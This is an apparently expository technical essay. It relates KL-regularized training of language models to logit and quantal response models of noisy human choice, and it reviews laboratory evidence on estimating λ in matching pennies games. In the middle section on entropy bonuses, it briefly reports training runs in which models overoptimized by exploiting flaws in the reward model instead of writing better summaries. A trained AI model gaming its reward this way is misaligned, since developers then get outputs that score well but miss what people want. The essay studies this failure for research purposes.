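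1. The trained policy attains the optimum of the KL-regularized objective.
2. That optimum has logit form.
3. Noisy rational choosers have choice probabilities of logit form.
4. So the trained policy is a noisy rational chooser.

The optimum provably has logit form, but whether training reaches it is an empirical question. For most reference policies, the form is the anchored one, and its payoffs are the training rewards. If the reward model's scores don't accurately reflect what people want, the policy is logit in those scores but need not be logit in what people value.

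The claim about noisy choosers holds only for some kinds of noise. Normally distributed disturbances, for instance, give slightly different probabilities. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, considers someone who picks the better option 90 percent of the time when the payoffs are 0 and 1, but only 60 percent of the time when they are 100 and 101. The logit rule cannot describe this person because it depends only on the difference between payoffs. Ke gives each option a weight that increases with its payoff and measures error-proneness by the weight divided by its rate of increase. With exponential weights this ratio is β at every payoff, so the logit rule describes a person who is equally error-prone at all payoff levels.

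Even if every noisy rational chooser followed the logit rule, that would not show that everything with logit probabilities is a noisy rational chooser. The procedure of drawing and rejecting responses is a counterexample, because it has logit probabilities but is not one.

In *Rational Imprecision*, Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) proved that behavior fitting any one of three descriptions fits all three. In the first, a person uses resources to reduce the randomness of their choices, as measured by entropy. In the second, the brain rescales values and adds double exponential noise. The third is a condition on how choice odds vary between menus. Choice frequencies alone therefore can't show whether the first or the second process produced them.

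Mistakes and changing tastes are just as hard to tell apart. Ke points out that the disturbances in a random utility model can be interpreted as either, and that both interpretations predict the same choices from a single menu. The predictions differ when a person first chooses between menus, because the value of a menu depends on whether the randomness comes from mistakes or changing tastes.

Suppose one menu contains only an option with a payoff of 1, while another also has an option with a payoff of 0. At β = 1, with no default favoring either option, a logit chooser takes the better option from the larger menu 73 percent of the time. The single-option menu is worth 1. The value of the larger one depends on the interpretation:

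| Source of randomness | Calculation | Value of the larger menu |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tastes | Expected highest payoff, including disturbances that average zero | 1.31 |
| Mistakes | Expected true payoff | 0.73 |
| Costly effort | Expected payoff minus the cost of control | 0.62 |

The extra option benefits people whose tastes change, because they might want it later, but someone who makes mistakes would be better off without it. Ke traces the calculation for mistakes to McKelvey and Palfrey's work on sequential games, where agent QRE uses it. The KL-regularized value corresponds to the calculation for costly effort.

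In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) interprets the entropy bonus as the value of being able to choose, so the randomness is not an error. Pitis distinguishes choice, where the agent could have acted differently, from chance, where the environment imposes an outcome. Two options worth 1 each are together worth 1 + 0.69β. If the agent instead had to spend effort to depart from a uniform default, they would together be worth only 1, because choosing between them at random takes no effort.

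Pitis derives the plain logit rule and the entropy bonus from requirements on how an agent should choose. The relative probability of two actions must depend only on the difference in their values. The probability of an action must depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Better actions must be more likely, and improving an action must never make the menu less valuable. The derivation relies heavily on the condition that links probability to lost value, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. A designer who rejects this assumption can still use the logit rule, but loses this justification for the entropy bonus.

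The comparison with noisy choosers is still useful for results that depend only on choice probabilities, such as how often a lower-reward response appears at a given β. It is unreliable for predicting what would reduce the apparent errors. If a person chooses poorly because information is hard to get, making it easier to get helps. The optimal KL-regularized policy already uses the exact rewards, so only changing the rewards, β or the reference policy would alter it.

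### Error by which standard?

At β = 1, the optimal policy in the repair example still answers "No" 28 percent of the time, which is not an error under its training objective, though it looks careless judged by reward alone. The objective subtracts β times the log ratio from the reward of each response. "No" has a reward of 0 and gains 0.77, because the optimal policy makes it less likely than the reference policy does. "Yes, partly" loses 0.23 from its reward of 1, and "Yes, fully" loses 1.23 from its reward of 2. All three end up at 0.77, which is β log Z. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy shows that the penalized rewards are always equal, so drawing one response rather than another is not a mistake.

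A person with control costs is also doing as well as possible once we count effort. But we can still call their choices mistakes, because effort is a means to the payoff and they would choose better if choosing well took no effort. In training, however, the penalty may protect something the developer wants, such as fluent text, so removing it could make the policy worse by the developer's own standards.

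Ke shows that a mistake-prone person can be worse off when an option improves. For example, a logit chooser with β = 1 almost always takes the better of two options with payoffs of 1 and −10. If the worse payoff rises to −1, the chooser takes that option 12 percent of the time, and the expected payoff falls from almost 1 to 0.76. The KL-regularized objective also differs from a mistake-prone person in this respect, because its optimal value, β log Z, increases whenever any reward increases.

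### Other penalties and other kinds of noise

The link between KL divergence and double exponential noise is one case of a general correspondence. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that every random utility model with suitably smooth noise has an equivalent penalty. Someone who maximizes expected payoff minus this penalty, with no disturbances at all, has the same choice probabilities. To construct it, let $W(u)$ be the expected highest total payoff when the base payoffs are $u$. The slope of $W$ with respect to one option's payoff is the probability of choosing that option. The penalty for a distribution $q$ is then

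$$V(q) = \max_u \left[\sum_i q_i u_i - W(u)\right]$$

Independent double exponential noise with scale β has the same effect on choice probabilities as a penalty of β times the policy's negative entropy, apart from a constant. Adding β log π<sub>ref</sub> to the payoffs turns this penalty into β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Fosgerau and colleagues explain that the penalty is minus the average disturbance of the winning option. An unlikely option wins only when its disturbance is unusually large. For double exponential noise with an average of zero, an option chosen with probability $q$ has an average disturbance of −β log $q$ when it wins. In the repair example, this is 1.28 for "No" and 1.07 for "Yes, fully". Adding these to their scores of −0.51 and −0.30 gives 0.77 for both options, which is also their penalized reward.

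A different noise distribution requires a different penalty. Normally distributed noise leads to the probit model, and noise that is correlated among similar options can lead to the nested logit model. Fosgerau and colleagues derive a generalized entropy for each of these models, in which the term for one option can depend on the probabilities of others. They also show that these entropies can serve as information costs. Learning about one option can then reveal something about similar ones, which the standard entropy cost does not allow.

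Not every penalty corresponds to a random utility model, because some penalties violate restrictions that random utility imposes. For example, improving one rival must reduce an option's probability, and this reduction must become smaller as another rival improves. Hofbauer and Sandholm found that with four or more options, no random utility model reproduces the choices that result from the penalty $-\sum_i \log q_i$.

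Apart from its scale and an added constant, the penalty $-\sum_i \log q_i$ is KL(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π) with a uniform reference policy. Penalizing this reversed divergence instead of KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) can therefore produce a policy that no random utility model explains. In the repair example at β = 1, the reversed penalty gives probabilities of about 0.27 for "No", 0.25 for "Yes, partly" and 0.48 for "Yes, fully", so the most likely response differs from the one under the usual penalty with the same rewards, reference policy and β. The coefficient on the reversed penalty is not the temperature of a logit rule, and its inverse is not comparable with the λ that economists estimate from human choices.

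## How a default distribution changes the logit rule

Debreu's bus example applies to any menu that contains near-duplicates, which are common in text. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a version in which the options are guesses at someone's favorite pet. If all guesses have the same reward, adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" lowers the plain logit probability of "dog" from a half to a third.

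A default distribution can remove this problem if the reference policy divides probability sensibly among synonyms. But it makes good responses hard to promote if the reference policy rarely produces them.

### Duplicates and paraphrases

Suppose a question has two equally good answers. The first has only one wording, and the second has nine equally likely wordings. All ten texts have the same reward, so plain logit gives each 10 percent, and the second answer gets 90 percent in total, whatever the temperature. For the two answers to be equally likely, the first answer's reward would have to be higher by β log 9, or about 2.2β. In general, plain logit treats an answer with $n$ wordings as if it had one wording and a reward higher by β log $n$.

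Now add a reference policy. Let $G$ be the set of wordings of one answer, all with reward $r_G$. The answer's total probability under the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(G) = \sum_{y \in G} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_G/\beta}}{Z} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G)\, e^{r_G/\beta}}{Z}$$

The number of wordings no longer affects each answer's probability. If the reference policy gave each answer 50 percent, each keeps 50 percent, and the nine wordings of the second answer get about 5.6 percent each. If it gave the first answer 80 percent, that answer keeps 80 percent. Adding a tenth wording of the second answer doesn't change either answer's probability, as long as the new wording's reference probability is taken from the other nine.

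We can therefore analyze answers instead of texts. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) does this for reasoning problems by grouping a model's solutions into strategies and using each strategy's total reference probability. Its formula for the reversed KL penalty also depends only on these totals, so the number of wordings doesn't appear there either.

The cancellation requires every wording of an answer to have the same reward, and a real reward model will not score paraphrases identically. Suppose the correct reward is 0 for all ten texts, but the reward model assigns 1 to one of the second answer's nine wordings. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 50 percent, the second answer's probability rises to 54 percent at β = 1 and to more than 99.9 percent at β = 0.1. An answer with many wordings has more chances of an accidental high score, and a low β magnifies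 the effect.

Duplicates can also distort the reward model before the policy is trained, and the reference policy can't correct that. In a thought experiment by Xu and colleagues, 60 percent of people prefer one kind of message and 40 percent prefer another. Labelers choose from a menu with two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so the choice shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. A reward model that assumes the logit rule then gives the less popular kind a higher reward, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. With one message of each kind on the menu, it would correctly give the popular kind the higher reward.

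Xu and colleagues found the same reversal in an experiment with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and the candidate responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Simulated labelers chose GPT-4's responses about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in around 70 percent of test cases. When each training menu had three responses from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50 percent. The experiment used one prompt, though Xu and colleagues report similar results with others. Comparing responses in pairs, as most developers do, avoids this failure. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalizes the idea as a requirement that adding copies of existing responses to the comparison data should not change the learned reward function.

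Some training methods have the problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of preferences in a population, uses the policy's own log probabilities as rewards. With enough data from the same population, it makes each popular message 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. If there are 10 popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, the popular messages together get 13 percent of the probability (15/115). Inclusive learning includes a KL penalty, but if the penalty's coefficient is fixed, its influence fades as the data grow. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long responses, because there are more ways to word a long message than a short one.

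The same issue arises outside language. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) point out that when several actions have the same result, a bonus for random actions may not produce varied results. They propose rewarding variety in the states an agent reaches.

### Fixed and endogenous defaults

In Matějka and McKay's theory of costly information, by contrast, the person chooses the default, and Matějka and McKay proved that such a person ignores duplicates. If the person knows that two buses always have the same payoff, adding the second bus doesn't change the probability of taking the train, and the two buses share the probability that the first one had.

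The theory also covers options that are similar but not identical. Suppose a train has a known payoff of 0.5, and each of two buses is equally likely to have a payoff of 0 or 1. If the buses always have the same payoff, the traveler takes a bus half the time. If their payoffs always differ, the traveler never takes the train, because one of the buses is sure to be better.

When the default is endogenous, adding a new option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The example below adapts one of Matějka and McKay's. A bridge is closed with probability 75 percent, and the traveler can investigate whether it is open, with an information penalty of β = 0.5.

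| Option | Payoff if the bridge is closed | Payoff if the bridge is open | Probability without the ferry | Probability with the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 28% |
| Ferry | 1 | −1 | not available | 72% |

When the train and the bus are the only options, investigating isn't worthwhile, and the traveler always takes the train. Adding the ferry, which is good when the bridge is closed and bad when it is open, makes it more valuable to know whether the bridge is open. The traveler now investigates, and takes the bus 95 percent of the time when the bridge is open.

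In a random utility model, adding an option cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen, because the scores of the existing options stay the same. The anchored logit rule with fixed weights has the same restriction, since a new option adds a positive term to $Z$ and so lowers the probability of every other option.

Several of Matějka and McKay's results therefore do not carry over to training with a fixed reference model. The optimal policy is not guaranteed to ignore duplicates, to adjust for similar options, or to choose an old option more often when a new one is added. Matějka and McKay show that when a person comes to expect more from an option, its default probability never falls and usually rises. In training, a higher reward makes a response more likely but leaves its reference probability unchanged.

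A reference model may still treat paraphrases sensibly because it learned from text in which people choose among them. But the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model even where that model is wrong. If a user adds an option to a list in the prompt, the reference policy may change substantially, and an old option could gain probability as a result.

Two conditions that Matějka and McKay derive for a person with fixed beliefs do carry over. First, changing one option's payoff does not affect the odds between two others. Second, if two options have equal payoffs, the odds between them do not depend on the size of that payoff. Both conditions follow from the anchored formula with fixed weights.

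### Rare and impossible responses

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that when every correct answer to a math problem has the same reward, lowering β during training does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20 percent of the time. Even as β approaches zero, the probability of each correct solution rises at most fivefold, so a solution that started at one in a million ends at five in a million. *SAGE* (2026) argues that this kind of training systematically neglects rare but correct lines of reasoning.

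A response that is rare under the reference policy can become as likely as a common one only if it has a higher reward. By the log-odds formula, the difference in reward must be β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities, or 6.9β if the common response is a thousand times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good options. One had a reward of 0.75, while the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the higher-reward option becomes the more likely one once β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, this change happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

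A response with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Tiny reference probabilities can also cause problems. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) considers reference policies that follow a normal distribution. If the distribution is very narrow, the penalty for actions far from its mean can be too large for a computer to handle.

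The optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, but that probability can be negligible. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy about 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other. Positive probability therefore guarantees little variety in practice, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from it that the optimal policy cannot collapse onto a few responses.

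GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either answer. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favored. The formula predicts that 1 stays more likely than 2, but it predicts that 2 disappears only if the original model almost never produced it. The objective therefore explains why training did not even out the two answers, but the training process probably also contributed to the complete collapse.

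Their remedy raises the reward of each good response by β times the log of how many times rarer it is than the most common good response. This exactly cancels the effect of the reference policy, so all good responses become equally likely. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. In that task, each answer has essentially one wording. In ordinary text, the effect that keeps rare answers rare also stops paraphrases from multiplying an answer's share. Canceling it there would bring back the paraphrase problem, and the answer with nine wordings would again get 90 percent of the probability.

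### Training without a reference policy

To see what the reference policy contributes, split the KL penalty into two parts:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

The first part rewards the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of its randomness. The second rewards text that the reference policy considers likely. With only the entropy bonus, the optimum is the plain logit rule, which gives every possible text, including gibberish, the same weight before accounting for reward.

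Almost all possible texts are gibberish. Suppose 10<sup>100</sup> of the roughly 10<sup>470</sup> possible texts of 100 tokens are good, and the rest all have the same lower reward. Under the plain logit rule, good texts need a reward advantage of about 852β to make up half of the output. If the reference policy already produces good text 10 percent of the time, an advantage of 2.2β is enough.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the entropy bonus. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to write summaries. Some runs had the usual KL penalty, while others had an entropy bonus and no reference policy. They divided the bonus by the length of the response, which makes the effective temperature lower for longer texts. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the models' summaries against reference summaries. Before reinforcement learning,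 the smaller model won 30 to 35 percent of these comparisons.

The results depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. At 10<sup>−6</sup>, a rate at which the KL penalty works well, the smaller model overoptimized with every entropy coefficient, exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At a tenth of that rate, successful runs won 50 to 55 percent of comparisons. But a run with an entropy coefficient of zero also won about 50 percent, so the entropy bonus explains little of the improvement.

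The larger model did worse. None of its runs with an entropy bonus beat the model they started from, even at a learning rate as low as 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. With a KL penalty, the same model did well at a learning rate 20 times as high with the same number of updates. Stricter limits on the size of each update did not fix the entropy runs.

Entropy fell and then stayed stable in the successful runs but rose in the overoptimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün take this as a sign that the bonus worsens reward model exploitation. The pattern fits the plain logit account, in which added randomness goes largely to bad text, but it is only a correlation. The experiments used two small models, one dataset and one automated judge.

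A reference policy does not guarantee success either. Two KL-penalized runs differed only in β, and one did well while the other overoptimized. Distance from the reference policy also does not determine by itself whether a run succeeds. The two models ended their entropy runs with almost the same KL divergence, but only the larger one collapsed.

One popular method, SimPO, does work without an explicit reference policy. It trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, and Çağatan and Akgün show that its training objective can be derived from the entropy-regularized one. They suggest that the fixed data partly replaces the reference policy, because the model never trains on text of its own that has drifted far from the original. SimPO also requires preferred responses to score higher than rejected ones by a set margin, which may act much like the reference term in similar methods.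 But the smaller Pythia model still overoptimized at every margin they tried when they trained it with SimPO at a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>.

Studies of mathematical reasoning report similar trouble with entropy bonuses. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model exploded by step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005, but not with 0.001. *TRE* (2026) attributes such failures to probability spreading to the huge number of unsuitable tokens. The risk to a response grows with its length. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of derailing the text, 97 percent of 32-token responses stay on track, but only 60 percent of 512-token ones do. In the paper's experiments, even the smallest bonus, which clearly helped at a length of 32 tokens, did not help at 512.

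The evidence on entropy bonuses is mixed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have achieved strong results both with and without them, and concludes that their value depends heavily on context. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes measuring entropy over a reduced set of tokens and adjusting the bonus's coefficient automatically. Restricting the tokens works like a crude default distribution, because the bonus no longer rewards the model for spreading probability over the whole vocabulary.

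## How well quantal response fits people in experiments

Economists have tested quantal response since the 1990s, mostly in laboratory games with small cash prizes. It usually predicts the direction in which people depart from Nash equilibrium, but estimates of λ vary a great deal from one game to the next.

### Estimating λ from play

To write QRE as an equation, let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that player $i$ takes action $j$, and let $\bar u_{ij}(p)$ be the expected payoff of that action when the other players follow $p$. A logit QRE is a set of probabilities that satisfies

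$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, \bar u_{ij}(p))}{\sum_k \exp(\lambda\, \bar u_{ik}(p))}$$

for every player and action at once. The probabilities determine the expected payoffs, and the payoffs determine the probabilities. In equilibrium this loop ends where it began, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Every finite game has at least one, because the loop is a continuous mapping from the set of possible probabilities to itself. If a game has several at the same λ, researchers usually pick the one they reach by starting at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and raising λ gradually.

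To estimate λ, an experimenter counts how often players took each action, $n_{ij}$, and looks for the λ that makes those counts most probable. This is the λ that maximizes

$$\log L(\lambda) = \sum_{i,j} n_{ij} \log p_{ij}(\lambda)$$

where $p_{ij}(\lambda)$ is the equilibrium probability at that λ. The calculation usually pools all subjects and assumes that they share one λ.

### An example: Ochs's matching pennies game

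In 1995, the economist Jack Ochs published an experiment with an asymmetric version of matching pennies. The row player wins when the two players choose the same action, and the column player wins when they choose differently. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays first action** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays second action** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

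In the Nash equilibrium, the column player takes the first action 20 percent of the time, which makes the row player indifferent (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). The row player takes each action half the time, which makes the column player indifferent. Changing the row player's payoff of 4 to 9 would alter the column player's probabilities but not the row player's. In Ochs's experiments, however, row players chose the first action more often when it paid more. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes his results for three versions of the game, with sixteen subjects in each.

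McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) fitted QRE to the version above, and Turocy's *Doing statistical game theory* (2016) reproduced their estimates of λ. Payoffs are in 1982 US cents, so λ is in units of 1/cent. "Observed" and "fitted" are the frequencies of the first action in the data and in the fitted QRE.

| Rounds | Row, observed | Row, fitted | Column, observed | Column, fitted | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
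| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | Effectively infinite |

We can check the fixed point for the first block. The row player's two winning payoffs are 1.114 and 0.279 cents. If the column player takes the first action 38.3 percent of the time, the row player's first action pays 0.427 cents on average and the second pays 0.172. Multiplying the difference of 0.255 by 1.85 gives log-odds of 0.47, or a 61.6 percent probability that the row player takes the first action. This matches the fitted value in the table, and the same calculation confirms the column player's probability.

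The calculation also shows why noise produces the pattern that Nash equilibrium misses. A noisy column player takes the first action more than 20 percent of the time, so the first action is better for the row player. The predicted size of the effect is less accurate. In the first block, the fitted frequency for row players is 9 percentage points too high. Goeree and colleagues found that a single noise level for all three of Ochs's games also overpredicts the response to payoffs.

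### How fragile the estimates are

λ is infinite in the last block because the observed play lies outside the range of the model and the closest point within it is the Nash equilibrium, not because the subjects had learned to play perfectly. Row players took the first action less than half the time, which no QRE of this game with a finite λ above zero allows. If they did so in equilibrium, the column player would do better with the first action and favor it, but then the row player would favor the first action too.

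Turocy compared these results with a quicker method that Bajari and Hortaçsu proposed in 2005. It calculates each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed frequencies and then fits the logit rule to those payoffs, which avoids solving for a fixed point. For the first three blocks it gives a λ of 1.01, 1.52 and 3.34. For the last block it gives zero, which means purely random choice, whereas the other standard method implied perfectly rational play in the same four rounds. The estimate is zero because both row and column players took the worse action more often than the better one, given how their opponents actually played. The logit rule can't produce that pattern, and its closest fit is choosing both actions equally often.

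Small samples can give poor estimates of λ even when the model is true. Turocy simulated 100 experiments in which both players followed the QRE of this game with λ = 1.5, each with 50 plays. The fixed-point method's estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half fell between 1.05 and 1.88. The quicker method's estimates averaged 1.35 and were the lower of the two in 86 of the 100 samples. Turocy points out that this bias may matter little to researchers who use the logit model mainly to estimate something else, such as attitudes to risk.

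McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted QRE to games from other experiments. They estimated λ at about 1.3 for a game with four actions per player that Barry O'Neill had studied, and about 0.25 for a game with five actions from Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. Like the Ochs estimates, these are based on payoffs in 1982 cents, so the differences between them don't come from the currency units. When the better of two actions pays one cent more, someone with a λ of 0.25 takes it 56 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for someone with a λ of 3.31.

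### Payoff size and attitudes to risk

Multiplying every payoff by 4 affects a logit chooser the same way as multiplying λ by 4, so higher stakes should make people more precise. In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this with four matching pennies games like Ochs's. The table gives payoffs in cents and averages the session results that Goeree and colleagues list. The last two columns give the λ each player would need to produce their observed frequencies in response to the other's observed play.

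| Game | Row's winning payoffs | Column's winning payoff | Row plays first action | Column plays first action | λ needed by row | λ needed by column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 or 10 | 10 | 64.2% | 22.7% | 0.046 | 0.43 |
| B | 90 or 10 | 40 | 63.0% | 24.5% | 0.037 | 0.11 |
| C | 360 or 40 | 40 | 59.3% | 25.5% | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| D | 40 or 10 | 10 | 55.0% | 32.5% | 0.032 | 0.73 |

Every payoff in game C is four times as large as in game A, yet neither player became more precise. Only the column player's payoffs rise from game A to game B, and the λ that fits this player's choices falls to a quarter of its value in game A. The column players behaved almost as if the size of their payoffs did not matter. McKelvey and coauthors reported that the predicted effects of payoff size did not appear in their data.

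The row and column players also need different values of λ. In game A, the column player's is about nine times the row player's. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, report that McKelvey and coauthors proposed a separate λ for each player because QRE with a single λ failed to fit these experiments. The improved fit is weak evidence for the model, because a game like this has only two frequencies to match, and two values of λ will match them perfectly whenever each player favors the better action.

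Goeree and colleagues proposed instead that some of what looks like noise may be risk aversion, which makes large payoffs less attractive than their money value suggests. In their model, a payoff of $x$ has utility $x^{1-r}$. At $r = 0$ people care only about average earnings, and at $r = 0.5$ a payoff four times as large is only twice as valuable.

They designed a game to separate risk aversion from noise. Each player chooses between a safe action, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.70 or $0.10. The row player's risky action pays $3.70 when the column player chooses the safe action, and the column player's risky action pays $3.70 when the row player also chooses the risky one. Suppose the players care only about average earnings, and the column player takes the risky action less than half the time. The row player then does better with the risky action and takes it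 more than half the time. But this makes the risky action better for the column player too, who would then take it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. QRE without risk aversion therefore requires column players to take the risky action at least half the time, whatever the level of noise. In the experiment, 68 subjects played ten rounds each. Column players took the risky action only 35 percent of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions.

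Adding risk aversion fixed the problem. The estimates of $r$ were nearly identical across three sets of experiments, but the estimates of noise were not. The table converts the noise estimates to λ, which is measured on a utility scale instead of in cents.

| Experiments | Risk aversion $r$ | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 100 |
| The safe and risky game | 0.44 | 6.7 |
| Games A to D | 0.43 | 24 |

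Goeree and colleagues suspect that the noise varied because of differences in payoff scales, subject pools and procedures. They also asked the subjects in their own game to choose between lotteries, and estimated a somewhat lower $r$ of 0.31 from those choices. With risk aversion in the model, the predictions for games B and C nearly coincide, so a single λ can account for the missing effect of the row player's higher payoffs. It is unclear from their data whether risk aversion is the right addition, because a model in which people misjudge probabilities fitted Ochs's games about as well. However, that fit required people to underweight small probabilities, and other research usually finds that they overweight them.

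### Could any behavior contradict the model?

By the early 2000s, QRE had fitted so many experiments that Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote that it "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash" and should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile and colleagues asked how much a good fit proves. They proved that the general form of QRE, which allows any distribution of payoff disturbances with mean zero, can fit any behavior in any single finite game, as long as every action has a positive probability. This holds even if the disturbances must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action but may be correlated. The logit version is the special case with independent double exponential disturbances.

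The proof starts from the observed frequencies. Once we know how everyone plays, each action's expected payoff is a fixed number, and we can find suitable disturbances for one player at a time. Suppose a player's two actions are worth 1 and 2, and the player takes the worse one 90 percent of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give simple constructions for such a case:

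- **Independent disturbances.** The better action has no disturbance. The worse action has a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Nine times out of ten the worse action totals 3 and wins.
- **Identically distributed disturbances.** Draw a point at random on a loop of length 20 and use its position as the better action's disturbance. For the worse action, move 2 units further around the loop. Both positions are uniformly distributed, but the worse action's disturbance is 2 higher except when the move passes the end of the loop, which happens one time in ten. Subtracting 10 from both makes them average zero.

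Repeating this for every player makes the observed play an equilibrium, because we calculated the expected payoffs from that play. As with the formula for KL-regularized policies, a good fit is evidence for the model only if we restrict the part we cannot observe.

QRE does rule out some behavior under the usual assumption that disturbances are independent and identically distributed, and Haile and colleagues did not claim otherwise. The logit version is stricter still. With one λ for both players, its predictions for Ochs's game lie on a single curve from random play to the Nash equilibrium. But how much the logit version rules out depends on the game. In one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, logit QRE gives one action a probability of nearly zero once λ passes a threshold. The other two can then split the rest in almost any proportion, as long as the better one gets at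 least half, so a close fit to data from that game is little evidence for the logit rule in particular.

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early version of the theorem by dropping the disturbances and restricting the choice probabilities directly. A regular QRE satisfies four axioms:

1. Every action has a positive probability.
2. Probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
3. Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others unchanged, raises its probability.
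4. Actions with higher expected payoffs have higher probabilities.

The prediction is now a set of possible outcomes. In one version of matching pennies, the row player earns 9 for matching on the first action, earns 1 for matching on the second, and loses 1 for a mismatch. The column player gains 1 from a mismatch and loses 1 from a match. The axioms require the row player to take the first action at least half the time, and the column player to take it between one sixth and one half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible combinations meet both conditions. The axioms also imply that the row player chooses the first action more often when its top payoff rises, as Ochs found. If each player can have a different λ, logit QRE can reach every point inside this set, so in this game it is no more precise than the axioms alone.

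The fourth axiom rules out some kinds of noise. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and their disturbances are normally distributed with a variance of 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the other two. The worst option then wins about a quarter of the time and the middle option almost never. Goeree and colleagues proved that a worse option cannot win more often than a better one if the disturbances are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They knew of no systematic evidence that people violate the axiom. Choices in the safe and risky game violate it only if we measure payoffs in money and ignore risk.

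Haile and colleagues preferred to compare behavior across games while assuming that the disturbances keep the same distribution. If a player's actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to the other, relative to the average action, then the combined probability of the top action, the top two, the top three and so on must not be lower in the second game. With only two actions, the test is whether a player chooses an action more often when its advantage grows. Games A and C fail this test if payoffs are measured in money. The row player's first action has an advantage of 13 cents in game A and 62 cents in game C, yet its frequency is 5 percentage points lower in game C. These averages come from only ten sessions, but the column player's averages also fail the test.

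Another of their tests removes actions from a player's menu. As in any random utility model, each remaining action must then be at least as likely as before. The test requires the other players' behavior to stay the same, which an experimenter can arrange by giving them payoffs that depend only on their own actions. With three actions, observing the full menu and all three pairs yields nine separate restrictions, none of which assumes a particular shape for the noise.

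All these tests infer players' beliefs from how their opponents behave, since QRE assumes that beliefs are correct. But from actions alone, we can't always tell whether a player responded sensibly to a mistaken belief or carelessly to a correct one. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, instead asked subjects to report their beliefs while systematically varying the payoffs, so they could examine how actions respond to beliefs separately from how beliefs relate to opponents' behavior.

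### Comparisons with rival models

The main alternatives to QRE drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond to level-0 players, and level-2 players respond to level-1 players. Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, but each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The responses can be exact or noisy. In Ochs's game with λ = 1.85, a noisy level-1 row player takes the first action 68 percent of the time, and a noisy level-2 column player takes the first action 32 percent of the time. The corresponding QRE probabilities are 62 and 38 percent.

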